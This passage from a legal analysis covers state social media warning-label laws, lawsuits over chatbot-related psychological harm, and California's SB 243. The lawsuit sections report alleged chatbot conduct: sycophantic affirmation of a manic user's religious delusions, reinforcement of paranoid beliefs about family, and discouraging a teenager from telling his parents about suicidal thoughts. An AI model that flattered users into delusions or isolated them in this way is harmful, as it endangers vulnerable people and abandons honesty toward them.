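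The Colorado judge found that the state's law probably violates the First Amendment. In May 2026, 18 attorneys general filed a brief supporting the state's appeal (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, 2026). Colorado's law was still blocked in mid-November, when Law360 reported the New York case (*NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). Minnesota's law was due to start on 1 July but was reported on hold that day (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). In August, Minnesota was still asking the judge to dismiss NetChoice's case (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026).

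Minnesota's law, which requires users to click, comes closest of the four to making companies ask for consent. A company might later cite the click as evidence that the user accepted the risk, but on Faden and Beauchamp's account it would be effective consent at most. The time-based triggers in the other laws reach heavy users better. But none of the four laws requires a company to compare a user's current use with their earlier use, so someone whose habits have changed a great deal could see the same message all year.

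### Minnesota's two warnings

Minnesota's health department has already written two very different sets of warnings under the same law. The first, issued on 27 February 2026, was four pages of labels on subjects such as sleep, self-esteem, algorithms and infinite scrolling. One label, quoted by MPR News (2026), warned users that the app "may repeatedly show similar or upsetting content", which might harm their mental health, and suggested muting or unfollowing accounts. Another, in Minnesota Lawyer (2026), advised people not to compare themselves with unreal things they saw online.

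NetChoice sued on 29 April. On 1 June, the department replaced all these labels with one message, which first states that the State of Minnesota requires it. The message continues, "Some studies have shown that too much social media use is linked to" symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and to harm to diet, sleep and body image. It ends with the details of a crisis line.

| | The February label on upsetting content | The June label |
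|---|---|---|
| Whose message it is | Not stated | The state's |
| Subject | What the app shows people | Social media use in general |
| Claim | This may harm your mental health | Some studies link too much use to harm |
| Advice | Mute, unfollow or mark posts "not interested"; contact a crisis line | Contact a crisis line |

The June label is easier to defend in court but less useful to most readers. A teenager who read the February label would learn something about how her feed works and what she could do about it. The June label has the same weakness as "When the fun stops, stop", because it leaves her to decide whether her own use is "too much", which is hard if the app has affected her judgement.

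NetChoice complains that the June label does not identify the studies, give the size of the link, mention contrary research or explain how much use is too much. A user might reasonably have the same complaints. But a label that included all this information would be long, and few people would read it.

### How a court tests a compelled warning

The government generally may not force people to speak, even to state facts. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that do this, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would serve it. This is difficult to prove. Minnesota's lawyers accept that laws like theirs often face this test, but they argue in their *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the warning label qualifies for an exception because it is commercial speech.

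The simplest example of commercial speech is an offer to sell something. In less obvious cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. NetChoice argues that the June label isn't an advertisement, refers to no particular product and earns the companies nothing. Minnesota's lawyers reply that signing in is a transaction in which users get access in return for their data and for seeing advertisements. They compare the label to a pamphlet on gun safety and suicide prevention that a Maryland county required gun shops to hand out. A federal appeals court upheld that requirement in 2024.

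The comparison has some force, because a warning at sign-in reaches people as they decide whether to use the product. But a newspaper's website also collects data and shows advertising in return for its articles, and most judges would surely object if a state put a mental health warning on its front page. Minnesota needs to explain why social media is more like a gun shop than a newspaper. Pauze reports that the Colorado judge decided that the speech in that case was not commercial and that the state's "laudable goal" did not justify compelling it.

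If the label is commercial speech, Minnesota can rely on a more lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and not unduly burdensome.

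The change in Minnesota's wording matters most for the first part of this test. The February label suggested that what an app shows people may affect their mental health, which is a claim about cause. In its brief, the state concedes that studies "have not definitively proven a causal relationship", but it defends the June label by arguing that the correlation is uncontroversial even if the cause is disputed. NetChoice replies that the whole subject is controversial, because reputable scientists disagree about it and courts are still hearing cases over it.

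Minnesota is right that "linked to" does not mean "causes", but many people will probably assume that a state wouldn't require a health warning about a mere correlation. Politicians can add to the confusion. New York's label attributes to the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, the claim that "excessive use may be associated with significant mental health harms". Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed that wording into law, likened the label to the warnings on cigarette packets and made a much stronger claim by summing up its message as "This is detrimental to your health" (Education Week, 2026).

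Minnesota's lawyers argue that the warning meets the second part of the test because it corrects a misleading impression the companies created. They quote Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2024 that most scientific evidence did not support a link between social media and mental health. They argue that the warning meets the third part because the law does not dictate the label's size or colour and lets companies add their own comments. NetChoice answers that companies may not add anything that makes the warning less prominent, and that interrupting every visit heavily burdens people who came to read or talk.

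A commercial warning that fails under *Zauderer* could still survive intermediate scrutiny if the state shows that it directly advances a substantial interest without restricting more speech than necessary. But these more lenient tests are available only for commercial speech. If the Minnesota judge agrees with the Colorado judge about whether the warnings are commercial speech, more careful wording will not be enough.

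### Warning before the science is settled

The requirement that a warning be uncontroversial is especially hard to meet for slow harms. A warning helps most when it comes early, but researchers may need years to measure a cumulative effect, and a state that waits for them to agree will warn the first users too late. The drug Mirapex carried no warning about gambling for eight years, even though regulators had far more power over its label than any state has over Instagram.

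Whether courts allow a health warning depends heavily on how settled the evidence is. In 2024, one federal appeals court accepted new cigarette warnings but rejected health warnings that Texas wanted on pornography websites. The dangers of smoking are well established, whereas the judges objected that the claims in the Texas warnings were subject to "good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute". NetChoice cites the Texas decision, and Minnesota's lawyers cite the one on cigarettes. The evidence on social media seems to fall between the two.

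Companies can also affect how long a dispute lasts, because they hold much of the data. Minnesota's lawyers cite allegations about a 2019 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. A staff researcher reportedly concluded that the study showed a causal effect, but Meta ended the project. A week is short, and people who know they are taking a break may expect to feel better. Even so, if a company could defeat a warning requirement by citing a lack of evidence, it would have a reason not to publish studies like this one.

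But there is a good argument for the strict rule. Governments are sometimes wrong about health, and a state that could compel warnings on weak evidence could use them to discourage people from reading things it dislikes. NetChoice quotes the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on young people and social media, which described the relationship with mental health as "complex and potentially bidirectional" and listed benefits such as support for marginalised teenagers. If a warning put those teenagers off social media, they might lose that support, as some patients may have lost something valuable after the antidepressant warning.

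K.G.M.'s case shows that a company can be liable for failing to warn while scientists still disagree. Her jury did not dictate a warning's wording, so a company that fears such a verdict can choose its own. This freedom makes the threat to free speech less direct, but it also leaves the company with little guidance about what warning would be enough.

### Whether people would keep reading

In its testimony on the New York bill, NetChoice predicted "warning fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to a message they have seen too often. This is plausible, and it would matter a great deal for psychological effects that build up slowly.

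Suppose a user has a 50 per cent chance of reading a warning the first time, and that each showing reduces the chance by a twentieth. These numbers are invented. After *n* showings, the expected number of readings is

0.5 × (1 − 0.95^*n*) ÷ 0.05.

This never exceeds 10, however often the warning appears, and about nine of those ten readings come in the first 45 showings.

| How often the warning appears | Showings a day | When 90% of the reading is over |
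|---|---|---|
| Every visit, for someone who opens five apps eight times a day each | 40 | Day 2 |
| Once a day on each of five apps | 5 | Day 9 |
| Once a day on one app | 1 | Day 45 |

On these assumptions, a warning at every visit is hardly better than a notice at sign-up. Someone who develops a problem in month nine will have stopped reading the warnings long before, even on the slowest schedule. In the model, attention never recovers, which is too pessimistic if a company changes the wording or leaves long gaps between warnings. Minnesota's February labels might have held people's attention longer because there were so many of them.

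Whether labels change behaviour could also matter in court, since intermediate scrutiny requires a law to advance the state's aim. Minnesota's lawyers argue that they don't need experimental proof and can rely partly on "simple common sense". But the British gambling slogan also seemed sensible, and it did not reduce betting in any of three experiments. A label that only improved people's understanding could still be worthwhile, because informed consent doesn't require them to use social media less. But Minnesota's aim is to protect health, so the state should want to know whether people who see the label use social media less or feel better.

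A platform could test whether a warning label works by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing their hours on the platform, beliefs and wellbeing with the other half's after six months. Once a state's law requires the label for every user, researchers can no longer make that comparison within the state, though they could still compare it with states that have no such law. A law that a court has blocked provides no evidence about whether its warning works.

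### Other ways to inform users

A state could require companies to publish their own data instead of a disputed health claim. According to figures that Minnesota's lawyers attribute to a Meta survey, 6.7 per cent of Instagram users had seen self-harm content in the previous seven days, as had 8.4 per cent of those aged 13 to 15. A notice with these figures would be about a particular product, and Meta would have trouble disputing its own survey. But the figures don't show whether the content harmed the people who saw it. Companies that had to publish their surveys might also stop running them, so a law would have to specify what they must measure.

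Appeals courts have disagreed about related disclosures. In 2024, the court that covers California ruled that a state could not make platforms report on how they moderate certain categories of content. In 2025, the court that covers New York treated a neutral requirement to disclose content moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech. A requirement to disclose data might therefore survive in New York but fail in California.

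Another possibility is a label that acknowledges uncertainty, for example by stating that researchers disagree about whether heavy use harms mental health and that some studies have found worse sleep and mood among heavy users. NetChoice could hardly object that such a label hides the controversy. But a judge could still decide that the label isn't commercial speech, and users may dismiss a warning that experts disagree. New York's label goes partway by mentioning possible benefits, although NetChoice argues that it misrepresents the Surgeon General's findings.

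NetChoice prefers that states warn the public themselves, through public campaigns and lessons in schools. This avoids compelled speech, and a state could be as blunt as it liked about the risks. It could also warn parents before they give a child a phone, which is the point at which K.G.M.'s mother said a warning would have changed her decision.

Instagram already tells teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes each day, and YouTube reminds minors to take breaks. NetChoice accepts that its members should offer help to users. Its main objection is to making companies deliver the state's claim that their products may be harmful. But a public campaign can't fully replace messages inside an app. A state can buy advertisements on Instagram, but Meta is much better placed to notice that a particular girl has started staying on the app until two every morning.

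## Lawsuits over psychological harm from chatbots

Minnesota, New York and the other states with warning laws wrote them for social media. People who say a chatbot harmed them have mostly sued under product liability and negligence law, as K.G.M. did, and several states have sued for deception. Most of the plaintiffs' accounts remain allegations. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no jury verdict in any chatbot injury case.

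### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Sewell had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, the company's chatbot service. Garcia's claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. According to Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article for plaintiffs' lawyers, the design faults she alleged included characters with human mannerisms and a lack of age checks and content filters.

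The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. On 21 May 2025, Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google over its part in developing Character.AI, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025).

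Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts developed this rule for physical goods and have usually refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned faults in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and that description would help the company avoid product liability.

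A missing age check is clearly a design issue, but sycophancy is harder to classify. Ines's lawyers could argue that training gave her chatbot a tendency to agree with people whatever the subject, and that this tendency is the fault. The company would answer that if anything harmed her, it was a series of opinions about her sister. Meta and K.G.M. had a similar argument over Instagram's feed, but a chatbot user's case is harder to make because the chatbot's answers are nearly the whole product, with no separate stream of other people's posts.

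If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, the First Amendment makes it much harder to hold a company liable for them. Conway left open whether they are. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, overstates the ruling by summarising it as a decision that the output is not protected, because a program that strings words together by probability lacks the human intention that expression requires. There is also a good argument for protection that doesn't depend on whether a program has intentions. An adult who values her conversations with a companion chatbot has an interest in receiving them, and if the output had no protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss religion with her.

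In July 2025, Conway refused to let the company appeal the ruling early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. No appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges can follow it but don't have to. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

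Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The bankruptcy generally stops people from pursuing lawsuits against the company itself and leaves them to claim a share of whatever its creditors can recover. That includes the proceeds of a sale for over $32 million, which still needed court approval in early December.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. According to the family, he started using ChatGPT for homework, and within months he was talking to it for four hours a day about depression and suicide. Courthouse News reports that the suit's seven claims include wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, according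 to Fortune (2025).

Lawyers in a group of eight cases that includes Raine allege that OpenAI failed to warn users and their parents about known hazards of foreseeable use. Warning Adam's parents would have partly avoided the difficulty of warning someone whose judgement is failing, just as K.G.M.'s mother could have acted when K.G.M. could not. A warning to parents might have mattered more in Adam's case, because his family says the chatbot discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers who may be in distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

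OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and attributed the harm in part to misuse, PC Gamer reports. It also cited a clause under which use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

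These terms may limit what OpenAI owes under a contract, but they are poor warnings. Users cannot learn from a ban on discussing self-harm that months of conversation might make such thoughts worse, and the ban works only if a person in crisis recognises the crisis and logs off. Makers are also generally responsible for misuse they can foresee. Since OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, it would have trouble calling such conversations unforeseeable. But it published that estimate six months after Adam died, so the jury would have to decide what the company knew, or should have known, before his death.

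OpenAI's defence based on its safeguards is stronger. The company says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Neither side's count proves much. A message urging someone to ring a crisis line also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the messages OpenAI cites. Directing Adam to help 100 times also would not excuse a dangerous answer. Jurors would have to read the conversations and see what followed each suggestion to get help.

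OpenAI could also argue that someone who had ignored 100 messages would have ignored another. That would weaken the argument that one more notice to Adam would have saved him. The Raines' case for warnings is therefore strongest for a notice to his parents months earlier, which wouldn't have depended on Adam heeding it.

The company also points to Adam's earlier illness. He told the chatbot that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. This makes causation harder for the family to prove, but it doesn't defeat the claim, because the Raines, like K.G.M., only have to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor. The defence also carries a risk for OpenAI, because the evidence comes from its own records. If Adam disclosed his history early, the company had reason to treat him as vulnerable from then on.

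San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with eleven other ChatGPT cases in February 2026. OpenAI supported grouping the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all twelve until a single judge could take them over. News outlets had reported no trial in Raine by early December.

### Michael Lines

Lawyers first asked the court to combine eight cases, five of which concern people who died. The plaintiffs in the other three are living adults, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who say they developed a delusional disorder because of ChatGPT. A living plaintiff can testify about whether a warning would have helped, though any answer given after the injury is partly a guess.

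Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026, when he was 34. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) gives an unusually detailed timeline. It presents only his side, and no court has tested his account.

Lines began using ChatGPT on 31 August 2023, when he asked for a poem about a pizzeria. For months he used it at most once or twice a month, for meals, weightlifting and questions about the stock market. In 2024 he received his diagnosis, read clinical literature about it and had regular treatment. That year GPT-4o became his default model, he bought a subscription, and he started using ChatGPT several times a week. By autumn he had told it about his diagnosis and medication. A memory feature, switched on by default, let ChatGPT use such details in later conversations.

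His questions then turned to scripture, although he was not religious. On 10 February 2025, he had a manic episode on a flight to Chicago and got into an altercation with the crew, and the plane diverted to Denver. On 1 March, he told ChatGPT that he believed he was the son of man but could not bring himself to really believe it. Later in the conversation, he wrote that he was worried he was "just in a crazy delusion". His lawyers quote a reply from ChatGPT that described a possible divine calling and treated his doubt as part of the journey.

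He challenged the chatbot again on 22 March, writing, "This is false. This is GPT manipulation." By then, the suit alleges, the chatbot was writing to him as Jesus, and it offered evidence that it was real. The next day it told him he was not deluded. He was losing sleep and had withdrawn from friends and family. He attempted suicide around 28 March and spent almost two weeks in hospital. He tried to stop using ChatGPT on 5 April but kept using it almost daily through April and May, until he recovered with professional help.

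| When a warning could have come | What it could have told him | Whether he could have acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, at sign-up | The chatbot tends to agree with its users | He would have understood it, but he used ChatGPT rarely and had little reason to remember it |
| Autumn 2024, after he disclosed his diagnosis | The chatbot may agree with unusual beliefs if you become manic, so ask your doctor or a friend to help you watch for signs | Probably, because he was in treatment and was reading about his illness |
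| 1 March 2025, when he said he might be deluded | A chatbot cannot confirm this belief, so contact your doctor or someone you trust today | Possibly, because he was still questioning the belief |
| 22–23 March 2025 | You are talking to a computer program, and the role-play has ended | Less likely without another person's help |
| 28 March 2025 | How to reach emergency help | He needed immediate help from other people, and a warning about the product came far too late |

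The autumn of 2024 seems to have been the best time to warn Lines, because he had the information he needed to understand why the warning applied to him and a doctor to discuss it with. OpenAI could have warned him then about chatbots' tendency to agree with users, since researchers had already published work on it. But it was much less clear whether this tendency worsens mania, and a maker only has to warn of risks that it knew or could have known about.

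Some people with bipolar disorder would also dislike a special warning. Many people with the disorder use chatbots without trouble, as Lines did for more than a year, and a message triggered by a diagnosis might feel like discrimination or lead people to hide their illness. OpenAI could give everyone the same message, but most users would then see a warning about mania that didn't apply to them.

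The conversation on 1 March fits the warning claim less well. Lines's lawyers argue that effective warnings "would have introduced necessary skepticism" into his relationship with the chatbot. But he was already sceptical, and he put his doubts to the chatbot at least twice. If the transcripts are as his lawyers present them, it replied each time with an argument against those doubts. A warning at the edge of the screen would have had to compete with that argument and with everything that followed. Lines had a good deal of insight that day but did not get an honest answer, so the complaint about 1 March seems stronger as a claim about design than about warnings.

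OpenAI's best defense is probably to dispute causation. Mania often brings religious or grandiose beliefs, sleeplessness and a flood of writing, with or without a chatbot. Lines had a manic episode three weeks before he told ChatGPT who he believed he was, so his heavier use and stranger questions may have been symptoms of an episode that had already begun. His lawyers call GPT-4o an "accelerant", which suggests they claim it worsened the episode rather than started it. He could win on that basis if he showed that someone in the same episode would probably have avoided the attempt or reached help sooner with a chatbot that had not confirmed his beliefs.

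In the suit, Lines's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the update of late April 2025, about four weeks after Lines's attempt, so the admission does not establish how the March version behaved, although his transcripts may. The lawyers also write that ChatGPT never told him to seek medical care in a series of chats that April, but they acknowledge that it recommended a practitioner for pain in his foot.

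*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) quotes a statement by Lines that the chatbot's role became clear to him when he looked back through his chat logs. The recovered patients on dopamine agonists described something similar. Lines's logs had existed all along, but in March he was in no state to see the change in them.

Two other adults sued in October 2026. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, alleges that ChatGPT manipulated both over several months until they developed "AI-induced psychosis", and says that they are recovering. Doctors do not recognise "AI-induced psychosis" as a diagnosis, and a jury would have to decide whether the chatbot caused their psychosis or they turned to it as they became ill. If Hill came to believe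 that she was hearing from the dead, it would have been useful to tell her early on that a chatbot can imitate a dead person but cannot pass on messages from them. She could probably have understood this at the start, although a grieving person might not want to accept it.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours using GPT-4o over several months, according to the complaints described in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His estate alleges that the chatbot strengthened his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. The estate's lawyers blame sycophancy and the memory feature, which carried earlier conversations into later ones. Adams's executor, First County Bank, has sued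 separately.

The public account gives fewer dates than Lines's, but it suggests three points at which somebody could have stepped in.

When Soelberg began using ChatGPT heavily, OpenAI could have notified him that the chatbot tends to accept a user's account of events and may build on it for months. He might have understood this if he was well. But Lyons, who brought the estate's case, wrote that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" in a delusional world, according to Courthouse News. That readiness helps explain why the chatbot was dangerous for him, but OpenAI could also cite it to argue that he would have disregarded a warning.

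Once he suspected surveillance, the notice would have had to tell him that the chatbot had no evidence for his suspicions. This might have steadied some people. But a person who thinks powerful enemies are watching him might conclude that they sent the message, so nobody can be confident it would have helped.

When he began to suspect his mother, Adams, she was the person most able to act. She could have left, called a doctor or asked someone to stay with them. But a warning on her son's screen would not have reached her, and a maker's ordinary duty to warn does not clearly extend to a user's relatives. California psychotherapists have a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. The estate accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence, but OpenAI can answer that it never agreed to be his therapist. To warn her, OpenAI would also have had to distinguish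 a real threat from fiction, anger or a true account of an abusive parent, and a mistaken message to a relative could itself endanger someone.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the estate's case because of the one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. One of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which might differ for self-harm and for harm to others. OpenAI could therefore have a duty to warn Soelberg that he might harm himself without having one to warn about the danger to Adams.

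This makes gradual harms difficult to plead. If a plaintiff describes the risk as "psychological harm", it is easier to prove that the company knew of it, but a warning in those words would have told Soelberg very little. A warning about months of agreement with a paranoid belief about one's family would be useful, but the company is less likely to have known of that specific risk.

### A woman who warned the company

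In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's conversations with ChatGPT. She says the chatbot fuelled his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, Doe alleges that OpenAI called her report of the abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. The man was later arrested on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

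If her account is right, someone who knew him had told the company what was happening, so it did not have to infer anything from his chats. Her claims, listed in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), include failure to warn and negligent entrustment. A person commits negligent entrustment by giving something dangerous to someone they know, or should know, is unfit to use it, for example by lending a car to a drunk friend. This claim suits a user who has lost insight better than failure to warn does, because it depends on what the company knew about him, not on how he would have responded to a warning.

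A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended from 13 April until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such emergency orders prevent possible harm while a court hears the evidence, and they are not findings that the company is liable. Companies should also let users respond to reports that they are delusional, because a controlling partner could make up a delusion to have someone's account closed.

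### The states' deception claims

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical guidance, encouraged self-harm or violence, reinforced delusions and fostered unhealthy dependence. Arizona challenges the product's design as well as its marketing. It also alleges that the chatbot encouraged children to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with parents or friends. OpenAI replies that it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them.

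These cases start from what OpenAI told the public, whereas Lines's warning claim starts from what it left out.

| | Failure to warn | Deception claim by a state |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did wrong | Gave no adequate warning of a danger | Created a false or misleading impression |
| Whose injury the case depends on | The plaintiff's | Nobody's in particular |
| What better information would have changed | The outcome for the plaintiff | The state need not show that it would have changed any one user's behaviour |
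| Usual remedy | Damages for the injured person | Penalties, refunds or an order to stop |

Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, under which the state can win even if no one was misled or harmed. Arizona has a similar rule. If Iowa proved that OpenAI had made a materially misleading claim about safety, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that a particular user was already ill or would have ignored the truth. The state therefore avoids the two hardest questions for Ines and Lines.

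An accurate safety claim can still mislead. Suppose a company advertises that its safeguards respond correctly to 95 per cent of messages from people in danger, and its tests support this. Someone in a long crisis sends 40 such messages. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 per cent. Real failures would probably cluster, especially if the safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, so the chance could be well below 87 per cent for most people and close to 100 per cent for a few. A user who read the 95 per cent figure would be unlikely to guess the cumulative risk or how much it could vary between people.

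States also have less of a free speech problem than Minnesota had with its warning labels, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. That argument is harder to make if a state is really objecting to the chatbot's answers. States must identify claims specific enough to be false, and judges usually treat general praise, such as calling a product helpful, as ordinary sales talk.

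OpenAI admitted in an August 2025 blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The states can use that admission to argue that its earlier assurances were misleading. If the claim concerns later users, OpenAI can reply that it had disclosed the problem, though few of them are likely to have read the post. Deception law may also give companies a reason to make fewer promises about safety. That would be an improvement if the promises were false, but not if companies stopped publishing useful test results.

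A win for the states might not help someone whose judgement is already failing. An order to correct ChatGPT's advertising would give people who start using it in January a more accurate picture while they can still act on it. The order would do little for those same people in September unless it also changed the product or required OpenAI to contact existing users.

### What courts have decided so far

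| Issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot is a product | Conway applied product liability to Character.AI's design; no reported ruling settles the question for ChatGPT |
| Whether its output is protected speech | Conway declined to treat it as speech at an early stage |
| Whether companies have a duty to warn | No final ruling against a chatbot company; Seeborg linked the claim to the specific risks it knew about |
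| Section 230 | No reported ruling in these cases |
| Arbitration | No reported ruling on whether sign-up terms bind the plaintiffs suing OpenAI |
| Whether a chatbot caused the harm | No reported jury decision |

Advocates on each side can make the law look more settled than it is. Advocate states that courts in Florida and California have recognised chatbot platforms as products, but the California decision it cites concerned social media. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a Minnesota law journal, treats the question as unsettled and suggests negligence claims are likely to depend on causation.

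In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling on that argument might have little bearing on a claim by someone like Lines, since a company's duty to a stranger whom a user attacks differs from its duty to the user.

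Section 230 applies less easily to chatbots than to social media because a chatbot composes its own answers. A company could still argue that those answers depend on users' prompts and on text that other people wrote. A court may accept that argument for some answers, such as a quotation from a website.

Arbitration would keep a case away from a jury, because the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. In September 2025, a Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to send her family's claim to arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the terms also capped the company's liability at $100. An adult would find it harder to escape such terms. The box Ines ticked on 1 January might then matter a great deal, even though it is almost no evidence of whether she understood the risk.

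If one of these cases reaches a jury, the jurors will have a more complete record than K.G.M.'s jury had. She could not show exactly what had appeared in her feed over fourteen years, but Lines can produce the dated messages he sent and received. Jurors could see when he first had doubts and what he read next. They would still have to infer how he would have responded to a warning he never received, and whether his illness would have taken the same course if he had stopped using the app.

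## Laws requiring chatbots to disclose risks and remind users

Legislatures have begun to specify what chatbot companies must tell users, though no jury has yet decided what a company should have told them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Most proposals would require companies to tell users, often repeatedly, that a chatbot is not human. Ines already knew that when she installed hers, but she did not know what eight months of conversation might do to her, and the best-known of these laws would not have required the company to tell her.

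### California's Senate Bill 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and some video game characters and voice assistants. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that a definition based on what a system can do may cover general-purpose tools. ChatGPT could therefore count as a companion chatbot in California even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as one.

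| Clause | What the company must do | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | State clearly that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human | All users |
| Crisis protocol | Have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish its details | All users |
| Minors | Disclose that they are talking to AI; every three hours of continuing use, remind them of this and to take a break; take reasonable measures against sexual content | Users the company knows are minors |
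| Suitability | Disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" | All users |
| Reports | From July 2027, give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of its protocols | The state, which publishes the data |
| Lawsuits | Pay anyone injured by a violation their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs | Injured people |

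These requirements do very little for an adult like Ines who knows she is using a chatbot. The company doesn't have to tell her that the chatbot is artificial, and the break reminders are for minors. She would see only the statement about suitability for minors, which is the only required statement that hints at harm to the user. It doesn't specify what the harm is, which minors are at risk or how much use is too much. It also appears in the app or browser, where many parents will never look.

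The break reminders at least depend on how long someone has been talking. A 15-year-old who chats from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. would get one at 11 p.m. and another at 2 a.m. But Gluck points out that the law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction or say how long a pause must be to restart the count. If ten minutes is enough, a teenager could talk to a companion all evening, with breaks for dinner and a shower, and never see a reminder.

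The state will not learn much about cumulative effects from the yearly reports either, because the law limits them to protocols and counts of crisis referrals. They will not include referral rates or how long people had been using the product before a referral. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals when one has a million users and the other has 100 million. The first would have referred people at 100 times the rate of the second, perhaps because its users are in more distress or because its software detects distress better.

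Anyone who sues under SB 243 must show that a violation caused their injury, so causation is a problem here too. A company that left out a notice would argue that the user already knew the information in it. The law's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that shows every required notice can still lose a failure-to-warn case. It would probably cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

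JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their endorsement of SB 243 after legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

### New York and the laws of 2026

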